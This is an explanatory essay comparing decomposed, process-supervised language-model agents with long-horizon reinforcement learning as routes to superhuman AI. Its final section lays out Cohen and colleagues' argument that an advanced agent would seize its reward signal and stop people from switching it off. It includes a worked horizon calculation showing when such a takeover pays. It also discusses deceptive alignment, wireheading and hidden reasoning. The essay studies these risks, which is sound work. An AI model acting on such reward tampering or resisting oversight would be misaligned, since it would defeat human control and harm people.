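# Routes to superhuman AI: decomposed language-model agents versus long-horizon reinforcement learning

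## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and ChatGPT and similar products are built on one. AI safety researchers disagree about how developers should take these models past human ability. On one route, each model stays fairly weak. The models reason in writing and split hard tasks into parts that a person can follow, and developers train the next model on the results. On the other route, developers reward a model for what it achieves over a long series of actions and let it work out how to achieve it. Critics of the first route doubt that it is strong enough or that developers would keep to it, while critics of the second doubt that anyone could trust the resulting system.

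Paul Christiano argued for the first route on 31 July 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He had helped to invent the feedback method behind ChatGPT and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The post mainly argued that the Center's evaluations team, now called METR, should publish more of what it found when testing AI agents. Some people feared that publication would speed up work on agents. Christiano replied in part that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Agents that rely on written reasoning and task-splitting seemed to him "the most plausible approach to bootstrapping subhuman systems into trusted superhuman systems". He added that for about seven years, using such agents in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace a human rater's, had seemed to him the easiest path to safety. A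 footnote traces the idea to posts he wrote in 2015 and 2016.

One commenter agreed "whole-heartedly" with the claim about bootstrapping but thought that it counted against the claim about reinforcement learning. The commenter wrote that long-horizon reinforcement learning is a different way to get superhuman systems, and that it encourages a capable enough agent to intervene in its own feedback. An agent does this when it takes control of whatever issues its reward instead of doing the task. Christiano replied that a system built only on written reasoning and decomposition would probably not be competitive. He would use both to get better answers and then train the model on those answers, with a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward never depends on an action's consequences. A reader of the thread asked what that form was. A good part of the disagreement was about what the term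 "reinforcement learning" covers.

### From a language model to an agent

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* explains. First, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text from the internet. Then people judge its answers, and developers use those judgements to make well-liked answers more likely. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

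The resulting model answers questions but takes no actions by itself. It becomes an agent when someone writes a program, called a scaffold, that runs it in a loop. The scaffold shows the model a goal and the current situation, the model writes an action such as a web search or a change to a file, and the scaffold carries out the action and includes the outcome in the next prompt. AutoGPT, a popular open-source project of 2023, worked roughly like this. Christiano had in mind a narrower kind of agent, made of parts that each solve a task people can understand and that are joined in ways people can understand. The term "language-model agent" now usually means any program that repeatedly calls a language model, with tools and memory, to carry out a task, even if its parts are opaque.

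Two techniques make agents stronger without retraining. The first is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. A model does a limited amount of computing for each word it produces, so writing out steps lets it keep intermediate results and build on them. A commenter under the essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argued that this is good for safety because the same underlying model becomes more capable while less of the work happens inside the black box and more of it in text that people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, treats this written reasoning as an opportunity to watch for bad intentions.

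The second technique is decomposition, in which separate model calls solve separate subtasks and pass on their results in readable form. The course summary *AGISF Week 4* (2023) gives the example of an OpenAI experiment on summarising books. A model summarises each page, then summarises the combined summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. No single call needs the whole book as input, unlike in a long chain of thought, where one model works from everything it has written so far. This is also a weakness, because a plot that runs through the whole book may not be apparent from any single page.

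Both are forms of amplification, which means getting better answers from the same model by using more time or more calls. Distillation makes the gain permanent. *AGISF Week 4* illustrates both with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Amplification is the search through many possible continuations, which finds a better move than the network's first guess. Distillation is training the network to propose that better move straight away. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. With language models, the slow system is the model together with its written reasoning and its helpers, and the fast system is the next model. This cycle is what "bootstrapping" means in Christiano's sentence. The scheme also needs each cycle to preserve the good behaviour of the previous model, and whether it does is a separate question.

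### How reinforcement learning assigns credit

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. At step t the model takes an action, and the training program issues a number, the reward r(t). The program then adds up the rewards that follow, and this sum is the return:

G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+H−1)

Training makes an action more likely if the return that follows is higher than usual for similar situations, and less likely if it is lower. The horizon, H, is the number of steps of reward that count toward the return. With H = 1, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward, but with a large H, an action that earns nothing immediately can still become more likely because it set up a large reward a hundred steps later. Many methods reduce the weight of later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, with γ slightly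 below 1, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

A language model can take a very large number of steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that the cutting edge of this training is moving to longer and longer tasks. As an indication of scale, it notes that METR let OpenAI's reasoning model o3 use about 16 million tokens (word fragments, read or written) on each task in one of its test suites. If the only reward for a long run is a pass or a fail at the end, the model gets at most one bit of information about everything it did. The essay estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

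Suppose a model has to take 50 actions to write a program that passes a set of tests. It reads files, drafts functions, runs the tests and fixes what fails. Developers could train it in several ways.

Imitation learning starts with recordings of programmers doing this sort of work. Training makes the model more likely to take the action the programmer took next, whether or not the tests pass. Imitation alone therefore doesn't reward the model for finding tricks that no programmer would try. But the model will copy the programmers' mistakes, and the training does little to raise it above their level.

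Outcome-based reward depends on the result of the actions. The training program runs the tests after action 50 and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With a horizon of 50 or more, every action in a successful run shares the credit. An ingenious design that no programmer would have thought of gets credit, but so does an edit to the test file that makes the tests pass whatever the program does, if the model happens to try one.

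With process-based reward, an overseer scores each action by judging the action itself, without using its results. An overseer who recognises the purpose of the proposed edit to the test file marks it down, even if the edit would lead to a pass. Christiano's definition in the thread lets the overseer draw on a written justification from the model, a debate about the action, or other AI assistants. This is still reinforcement learning, and the model can learn actions that no programmer would have demonstrated, provided the overseer recognises them as good. If the overseer misses what is wrong with an action, the model still gets rewarded for it. The distinction between process and outcomes is not perfectly sharp, because an overseer who discusses a proposal with a large group before scoring it has already let the proposal affect those people.

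The idea has gone by several names, which has added to the confusion about it. According to the post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the writer Holden Karnofsky got it mainly from Christiano and cited an earlier post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the non-profit Ought. It is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the AI is trained to optimize only one step ahead, while the overseer may look as far ahead as he or she can. The post's own writer at first misunderstood Karnofsky, and it took a 7,000-word comment thread to clear this up.

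### Superhuman and trusted

Christiano's post does not define "superhuman" or "trusted". In this debate, a superhuman system is one that outperforms the best people, usually across a wide range of work that includes science and engineering. A trusted system is one whose developers have good grounds to believe that it does not work against them. A system can easily be one without the other, because trust depends on the developers' evidence about the system rather than on how well it performs.

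A model that imitates competent programmers might earn trust but never outdo them. If developers instead reward a model for passing tests, it might outdo every programmer, but they may know little more about its programs than that they passed. Even a harmless system might not count as trusted, because nobody can tell it apart from one that is behaving well until it has a chance to do harm. A pocket calculator is both superhuman and trusted, but only because it does one narrow thing and engineers can account for every part of it.

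*AGISF Week 4* describes the usual trade-off between maximising a reward and imitating people. Maximising a reward can take a system past human ability, at the risk that the reward is only a proxy for what people wanted. Imitation carries less of that risk but stays near human level. Bootstrapping is an attempt to avoid the trade-off by starting with models that people can check and keeping them as easy to check as possible as they become more capable.

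### Two choices that often get run together

Developers make two separate choices, although the phrase "two routes" suggests only one. They decide whether to use one model for the whole task or several calls with readable results passed between them. They also decide whether to train the parts by judging actions or by rewarding results. Using chain of thought does not determine either choice, since one model working alone can write out its reasoning and developers can train it in either way.

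| | Training judges the action itself (imitation or process-based reward) | Training rewards results |
|---|---|---|
| **One model does the whole task** | A chat assistant that learns from human demonstrations and from raters' scores for single replies | OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in writing and whose training rewards better final answers |
| **Several calls, with readable results passed between them** | A literature-review assistant whose parts each learn one step from human examples | WebGPT, a system that searches the web and learns which queries lead to highly rated answers |

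The lower row comes from Ought, whose 2022 essay contrasted supervising a process with supervising outcomes. Much like a careful reader, its literature review system clarifies the question, searches for candidate papers, and checks whether each is a randomised trial, studies people similar to the person asking, and has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none pass. People can demonstrate and grade each step separately. WebGPT also has readable steps. It first learned to search by imitating people's browsing, including their queries, and was later trained to favour queries that led to a highly rated final answer. Ought therefore places it between process and outcome supervision, and expects most real systems to end up somewhere in between as well.

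The upper right cell shows why a model's text can be readable even when its steps are not. *o1 is a bad idea* points out that this kind of training reinforces any pattern in the written reasoning that leads to better answers. The pattern may be sounder reasoning, but it may also be a subtle way for the model to prompt itself or, in principle, a private language.

The two choices also affect each other, because the parts of a decomposed system can lose their intended meaning in training. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without studying human games, contains three neural networks. One turns the board into an internal description, another predicts how that description changes after a move, and the third evaluates positions and suggests moves. The design is decomposed, with a model of the world in the middle, but training is end to end and tunes all three networks together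 for reward and for consistency with one another. As Ought observes, the middle network need not represent anything that a person would recognise as a board.

Christiano's proposal belongs in the lower left cell, and what his commenter feared belongs in the upper right, with a very long horizon. The other positions in the debate mostly differ over which of the two choices matters more, and over whether developers are free to make them. The computer scientist Michael K. Cohen has argued in formal work that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over long horizons would have reason to take control of its own reward. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* likewise attributes the danger to reinforcement learning, and describes composition as fairly harmless. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that developers would do more end-to-end training on complicated environments,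 so readable agents would not last. Ought also saw pressure toward end-to-end training, because it improves almost any system's score on a given measure, but thought in 2022 that the outcome was still undecided. Christiano thought that, for a given level of performance, it was safer to rely on agents than on a larger model.

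## The case for building up from weaker models

Building up begins with a language model that its developers have good grounds to trust, usually because it is too weak to deceive them and people can check its answers. The developers amplify it by having it reason in writing and divide hard questions among several copies of itself, then distil the group into a new model. They can train the new model to reproduce the group's answers to many questions, or train it on the group's scores of its own attempts. Once the new model can do in one call roughly what the group did in many, they amplify it in the same way.

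Suppose a company wants to find security flaws in programs. Each program has ten modules, each module has ten functions, and ten simple checks settle whether a function is safe. The starting model can do one check per call, so a function takes 10 calls, a module 100 and the whole program 1,000, leaving aside the 111 calls that hand out the work and combine the answers. With distillation, the company first trains a second model on the verdicts about functions. That model judges a function in one call, so it can check a module in ten. The company then trains a third model on the verdicts about modules, and that model can check a program in ten calls. A fourth model, trained on the verdicts about programs, checks a whole program in one call. At each stage, producing a verdict to train on took only ten calls to the previous model.

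The intermediate models also greatly reduce the number of calls needed for training. With 100,000 training examples per round, the three rounds take 3 million calls. Without the intermediate models, the company would need 100 million calls to produce the last round's examples, and each further level would multiply that figure by ten. This example assumes that every flaw sits inside a single function and that no model loses anything in training. Real programs often fail because of how their parts interact, and it would take experiments to find out how many real tasks split up this neatly.

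Distillation also makes the system's reasoning somewhat harder to read. The 1,000-call system leaves a written answer for every check, so an engineer who doubts its verdict can trace it back to a line of code. The fourth model reaches its verdict inside the network. The company can ask it to write out its reasons, or rerun a sample of programs the slow way and compare. But in everyday use, the company trusts the fourth model because of how it was trained, so it needs some reason to think that training preserves trustworthiness.

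### Why trust should carry over

The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. M(0) is the starting model, and A(n) is a group of copies of M(n) working on a question together. In each round, A(n) oversees the training of M(n+1). The argument starts from the premise that M(0) is trustworthy. If M(n) is trustworthy, so is A(n), because it consists only of copies of M(n) and the readable steps that join them. If A(n) is also stronger than M(n+1), it recognises and discourages bad behaviour during training, so M(n+1) becomes trustworthy too. The same reasoning applies to each later model.

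If M(20) were far more capable than people, they could not supervise it by themselves. A(19) supervises it for them, and their trust in A(19) rests on a chain of such supervision that starts with a model they checked themselves. The overseer in each round needs only a modest advantage over the model it trains. It can keep that advantage even though M(n+1) is meant to become about as good as A(n), because it can use many calls on a single answer and because judging an answer is often easier than coming up with it. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano pointed out that anyone able to go through every possibility can find the best one just by reliably determining which of two is better.

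Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. People can establish that M(0) is trustworthy.
2. Trustworthy copies remain trustworthy when they work as a group.
3. The group can do more than one copy can, and training passes on most of the gain to the next model.
4. The group can tell good work from bad, even if the new model has picked up knowledge that it does not write down.
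5. A model that does well under the overseer's judgement also behaves well when no overseer is judging it.
6. Small failures do not add up over many rounds.

Developers can measure whether a group outperforms a single copy, and they can examine a weak model at length. The rest of the argument is harder to check, because a model that conceals a failure looks the same as a model without one. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal it holds, would be especially damaging because the deceptive model would pass its own training and then oversee the next model. Critics have also challenged the inference that a group of trustworthy copies is itself trustworthy.

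### From approval to amplification

The overseer's role goes back to 2014, when Christiano described approval-directed agents. He imagined a person, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with a goal would instead rank the actions by how well they served that goal, whatever Hugh thought of them.

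This limits what Arthur can do. In chess, for example, it plays the moves Hugh considers good, even if better ones exist. Christiano thought the limit was worth accepting because mistakes in the set-up would do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and people soon notice. By contrast, an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

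Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best option a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so he drives across. Hugh can prevent this by rating a fatal crossing far below a needless detour.

Christiano wanted to start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both together. That requires the simple overseers to recognise real improvements and approve of stronger replacements. At first he doubted that anyone could build such agents by black-box search, in which a program tries many possible systems and keeps those that perform well, without anyone understanding how they work inside. He later came to think that ordinary neural-network training would probably be enough.

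A further problem was where the overseer's good judgement would come from. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a post on the explanatory site Arbital, Christiano supposed that he had a very powerful prediction algorithm and was trying to build a machine that did what he wanted. A function that returned the right answer to any question would be enough, because the machine could compute the answer to "What should the machine do?" and act on it. He would accept answers that were only very good, since a very good machine could design a better successor. His method for getting such answers uses intermediate questions, including which methods are best for answering the original question.

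In a 2023 footnote to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano wrote that his early 2015 post had described language-model agents in essentially the form he still found most plausible. He thought the clearest early statement was ALBA, a 2016 protocol in which models that have learned from human feedback solve harder problems through chain of thought and decomposition. Slides from a talk (Christiano, 2017) present ALBA as the aligned counterpart of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its code imports an existing learning algorithm, and the key challenge is to produce the reward function. Reinforcement learning was therefore already part of the scheme in 2016, but ALBA changed the source of the reward.

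An early response to ALBA, the post *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?*, calls the proposal good in practice but doubts that it makes sense to call an agent "still" aligned after it gains capacity. A reward may match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances but not in those that only a more capable agent would bring about.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published a version for neural networks in 2018 under the name iterated amplification. A person shows how to split questions into subquestions, and the current model answers the subquestions. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Training runs continuously, so the latest version of the model always answers the subquestions. They tried it on small algorithmic problems, with no questions in English. The work showed that the training loop can run, but left open whether it would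 help with tasks that people care about.

### Supervising work when nobody can see the result

People often trust work before they have seen its results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists can't check their dates for the first stone tools, so they reason from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from iron-bearing minerals that record the earth's magnetic polarity when the sediment was laid down.

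Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, wanted to make machine learning trustworthy by reducing long tasks to short ones that each make sense independently, an approach known as factored cognition. People can then demonstrate each short task and give feedback on it. They can also demonstrate how to divide up a task, so the system can learn to split larger problems itself.

Ought first argues that breaking tasks into short ones could make AI more useful. Developers can learn within days whether a change keeps people watching videos, but would have to wait decades to learn whether a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects was right. Training on outcomes therefore tends to improve abilities with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations or designing toxic molecules. Ought would rather see AI get better at policy, long-range planning and AI safety research,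 where outcome data are hard or impossible to get. If those tasks can be broken into short ones, developers can train for them without waiting for the outcomes.

The other argument is about safety. Suppose that an AI system advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Outcome-based training would reward it for high returns, however it achieved them. But returns are only a proxy for what the business's owners and everyone else want, and a sufficiently capable system might find it easier to raise the measured returns by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by giving good advice. Under Ought's alternative, the system learns to recommend decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who examines each one thoroughly with the help of other AI tools.

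Breaking up the work into parts with little computing power and little hidden memory also limits how much knowledge each part can hold that people cannot follow. Ought thought the worst failures would come from models with extensive knowledge of this kind, comparable to whole new branches of science.

The argument about usefulness is weaker in programming and mathematics, where outcomes are often easy to check because a computer can run the tests or verify the proof. In those fields, lack of outcome data is no reason to avoid rewarding outcomes, so only the safety argument remains. Supervising the process also leaves people's mistakes in place. A literature review can follow every approved step and still reach a false conclusion if the steps are bad, and nothing in the training would reveal it.

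Ought hoped that process-based systems might help to keep themselves process-based. For example, one part of such a system might propose adjusting some weights to raise the overall score, and a second part might reject the proposal because it would leave a component without a clear role of its own. One reader was unconvinced, and Ought conceded that the effect was weaker than the pull towards training on outcomes. It works only within a single system, and only if there is a fairly clear line between parts that have a role and parts that don't. Ought thought that people would probably be in a good position if most systems were largely process-based when AI became transformative, even with small amounts of training on outcomes.

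### Christiano's arguments of 2023

By 2023, crude versions of the agents Christiano had described in theory existed. Suppose someone tells AutoGPT to raise money for a charity. Each time the scaffold prompts the model for the next action, the model's answer draws on what it has learned about how people pursue such goals and which steps they approve of. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that a guess about human approval therefore influences every step. Even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable, such as stealing the money. This protection depends on the guess being accurate, and it weakens if later training teaches the model to prefer whatever raises the most money.

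The user also doesn't have to express the goal as a number. Earlier reinforcement learning needed a score that a program could compute, and such scores often leave out part of what people want. AutoGPT takes a goal written as a sentence, which the model interprets much as a person would. Christiano concluded that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. His forecast was about agents that aren't trained on measured results, so it is weak evidence about agents that are.

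Christiano also expected good scaffolds to make weaker models sufficient. Developers could build AI that helps substantially with safety research from one very large model, or from several copies of a smaller model that reasons in writing. He preferred the smaller model because he thought the risk of deceptive alignment depended directly on the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. People design the connections between the copies, so training has less opportunity to shape the system as a whole. The argument compares systems of equal ability. If better scaffolds only led developers to put the largest available model inside them, the system would be more capable but no safer.

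Splitting up a task also gives people more places to inspect the work and intervene. In the security example, an engineer could insert a known flaw into one function and see whether the model reports it. Another model could review each verdict before the scaffold passes it on. With one opaque model, the engineer sees only the program and the verdict, and can do little in between except study the network's internal activity. Christiano considered this a good reason to decompose tasks even without a specific theory of how AI might go wrong.

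Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano also argued that if they spent only millions on agents, they would miss easy improvements, and progress might later speed up suddenly as investment caught up. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, although he found anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety work as a day now. On those figures, the day lost now and the half day gained later are worth the same, which fits his ambivalence. He would strongly discourage anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, because ordinary AI researchers would find the improvements anyway.

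The timing argument does support building on weaker models in one case, where existing models could already transform the economy given the right scaffold. Christiano thought the priority should then be to slow progress beyond GPT-4 and use the relatively safe models of the day instead. He allowed that agents might bring new dangers, which would make him even keener to explore them early.

### Why reinforcement learning comes back in

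None of this requires reinforcement learning, and the commenter who agreed with Christiano about bootstrapping wanted to leave reinforcement learning out. Christiano answered with a concern about competition, which he had explained in his 2017 slides. His aim was an aligned version of whatever kind of AI actually works. If the aligned version performs worse or costs more, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. People then face a legal and political problem, which gets harder the further the aligned version falls short.

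In the discussion of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he listed the options roughly from safest to most competitive. The safest would be to build no powerful AI for a very long time, but he thought this would need strong global coordination and give up a great deal of value. Developers could also stop at chain of thought and never train its results back into the model, but he guessed that this would not be competitive enough. Distillation by imitation would be much more competitive, but he still saw a very good chance that it would fall short.

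His reason was that imitation "significantly impairs performance and creates all kinds of artifacts". A new model usually cannot match the slow system in everything. The imitation objective rewards copying the slow system's phrasing and habits as well as getting the substance right, so the model uses some of its capacity on details that don't matter. It may also copy the look of a long argument without being able to do the reasoning. If the overseer scores the new model's own answers instead, the model can reach a good answer by whatever method works.

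Christiano therefore wanted process-based reward in the distillation step, with the slow system as the overseer. He thought this was about as safe as imitation and had heard no persuasive argument to the contrary. He estimated it might cut the probability of "deal-breaking uncompetitiveness" by 30 per cent compared with imitation. If he meant a proportional cut, a 50 per cent chance of failure would fall to 35 per cent. He still saw a good chance that process-based reward would not be enough, in which case developers would need new techniques or have to bring in outcomes "prudently". David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed this kind of training, under its newer name MONA, in an interview with Filan (2025).

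The commenter doubted that competition was so unforgiving. Very few countries have nuclear weapons, although a simple theory of competition would predict many more. Wealthy countries also turn down large economic gains that they see as threatening, for example by restricting immigration. The commenter added that if advanced reinforcement learning were illegal, a state could enforce the ban with a vast number of AI systems trained by imitation. Christiano accepted that controlling AI might not be much harder than controlling nuclear weapons, but he thought it would have to go somewhat better than nuclear control had. Much of his case for reinforcement learning therefore depends on a judgement about politics. Someone who expects governments to enforce limits can be content with imitation, and has less reason to accept whatever extra risk reinforcement learning brings.

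### Goals written in plain language

The philosopher Simon Goldstein replied to Christiano's post with a link to a different argument that agents are a particularly safe route. The argument, which he and Kirk-Giannini make in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, depends on where an agent keeps its goals and beliefs. A language agent in their sense has a language model and one or more text files containing sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. A program determines how the model uses these sentences. The agent adds a summary of what it observes to its beliefs, and the model then forms a plan from the stored beliefs and desires.

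The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant has a written backstory and a growing file of memories. The model scores memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, starts the day planning to run in a local election and spends it winning people over. By evening the whole town is talking about his chances. An observer can read in Sam's file why he is campaigning.

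Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design reduces three familiar problems. The first is a reward that fails to capture what people want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over.

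A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One system, trained to open chests with keys when keys were scarce, kept collecting keys even when it had more than enough. A language agent that takes into account what keys are for would stop once it had one for each chest. If two features, such as a colour and a shape, always occur together in training, a person can tell the agent which one matters.

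The third problem is that people cannot tell why a neural network does what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the language model inside the agent remains opaque. They compare it to the neurons in a human brain, which are just as hard to read, yet people still explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. If a language agent planned to seize power, the plan would be in its files, and a weaker AI system could search the files for such plans.

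The estimate of how much this matters starts from figures the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each probability in the table is conditional on the statements in the rows above it being true and on people having built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can pursue a wide range of complex long-term plans.

| Statement | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
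|---|---|---|---|
| Building safe systems is much harder than building equally capable unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four together** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

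The two revised totals differ by a factor of nearly forty, and the reductions behind them are assumptions rather than measurements. These reductions also combine two judgements, that language agents are safer and that developers will use them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the effect as a roughly tenfold reduction.

The main weakness of this design is that the language model inside the agent might develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and because its weights do not change while the agent runs. To pursue a plan over time, the model would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. Miles Turpin and colleagues found evidence that models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, but Goldstein and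 Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce the result with GPT-4. These arguments apply well to Smallville, whose designers put an existing chatbot model into a scaffold. They are weaker for a model that developers train to act as an agent, since such a model can learn what its outputs do.

A sentence in a file also controls an agent only to the extent that the model acts on it as people intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini originally wrote that language agents "have desires and beliefs". In the journal version, they write that the agents function as though they do, and that none of the arguments depends on real mental states. Even so, the agent's behaviour has to match the sentences, and whether it does depends on how developers trained the model.

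Christiano's case for safety relies instead on people being able to understand each subtask and judge each action, and his agents do not need a file of desires. Sam Moore's file makes him a language agent in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's sense even if one model does all his thinking and nobody has rated his actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the safest path may be to keep a model like GPT-4 for the reasoning and give the agent a longer memory and better ways to act. If language agents prove worse at tasks that need practical know-how, the two would add modules that use reinforcement learning for narrow skills. They don't propose training the agent's results back into the model, as Christiano does to keep the system competitive. That training would remove one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safeguards, because a model that learns from the agent's work can carry information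 forward in its weights, where nobody can read it.

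## The case that long-horizon reinforcement learning is the greater danger

The commenter who wanted to leave reinforcement learning out had one failure in mind, an agent taking control of whatever issues its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the most detailed argument that a capable agent would do this. They consider an ideal agent that must learn its goal from what it observes, and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward the agent receives, and the referent is whatever people meant to reward.

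Wireheading occurs when an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classifies it as a kind of reward hacking that needs its own remedy. Developers can remedy ordinary reward hacking with a reward that describes the task better, but wireheading requires a design that prevents the agent from gaining control of the reward signal.

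### A box and a camera

The paper's example uses a magic box to set aside the problem of finding out what people want. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a description of how the world works, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

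Cohen went through the example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent could suppose that its reward equals either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. He calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computer than the camera is. Both models fit the data perfectly, since the two numbers have always been the same so far. Under the distal model the agent should improve the world, but under the proximal model it could get the same reward by showing the camera a picture of the number 1.

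The agent can test which model is wrong by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If the reward stays at 0.6, the proximal model is wrong, and if it jumps to 1, the distal model is wrong. In this setup, the reward will jump to 1, because the computer receives only the camera's image. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation could refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

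Developers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this reward does not count". Cohen replied that this training also fits a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Such tricks do make the proximal model more complicated, and he wanted researchers to find out whether enough of them would lead an agent to ignore it.

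### The six premises

The argument that a capable agent would go on to seize its reward signal has six premises. The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could. Cohen thinks many tasks require this. For example, an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the early attempts to work out what each game rewards, or it will waste most of the later ones.

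The second premise is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever it expects to gain more reward from the information than it gives up to get it. An agent with a long future and two plausible hypotheses should therefore experiment, while an agent that cares only about its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other should not. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this premise, so he does not think it has to be true of every agent. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way.

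Third, the agent must not dismiss the proximal model from the start. Cohen thinks a chess program probably would dismiss it. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model that includes Earth and a computer simulating a chess game, and it is hard to see which pawn move could test between the two. An agent that works with computers, cameras and people needs most of the longer model anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

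The fourth premise is that experiments take little effort, as the one with the sheet of paper does. If all four premises hold, the agent will run the experiment and adopt the proximal model.

The last two premises are that some plan available to the agent would let it secure the reward signal permanently, and that the agent is capable enough to carry out that plan against people who want to stop it. Cohen thinks an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has such a plan, and an agent much more capable than people would probably succeed.

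The plan has to be this drastic because small tampering doesn't last. If the agent taped a number over the lens, or broke into its own computer and set the reward in memory to the maximum, people would notice and switch it off. To keep collecting the maximum, it also has to prevent anyone from interfering, and it can always do a little more to protect its reward. Cohen's example is a defence against comets, which would make a nearly certain reward slightly more certain. People need energy to grow food, and the agent could use the same energy to protect its reward. Cohen and Hutter concluded, in an article republished by The Decoder, that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

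The basic worry predates the 2022 paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score, and suggests that the problem may get worse with agents that act over longer timescales. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes a grid with one special tile where an agent can alter its own sensors so that every reward reads as roughly 10 quadrillion. The designers built in that opportunity, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later explained how an agent could discover one from its own data without anyone marking it.

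### Why the horizon matters

Seizing the signal takes time, so it pays only if later rewards count for enough. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 at every step. Seizing the signal takes 50 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and after that it earns 1 at every step. Over a horizon of H steps, where H is at least 50, honest work earns 0.6 × H and seizing the signal earns H − 50. Seizing the signal is better when

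H − 50 > 0.6 × H, which means 0.4 × H > 50, or H > 125.

| Horizon in steps | Total from honest work | Total from seizing the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 125 | 75 | 75 |
| 200 | 120 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 950 |

If honest work earns h per step and the takeover lasts c steps, an agent gains by seizing the reward signal once its horizon exceeds c/(1−h) steps. Increasing the reward for honest work raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. For a 50-step takeover, a reward of 0.95 per step raises the threshold to 1,000 steps.

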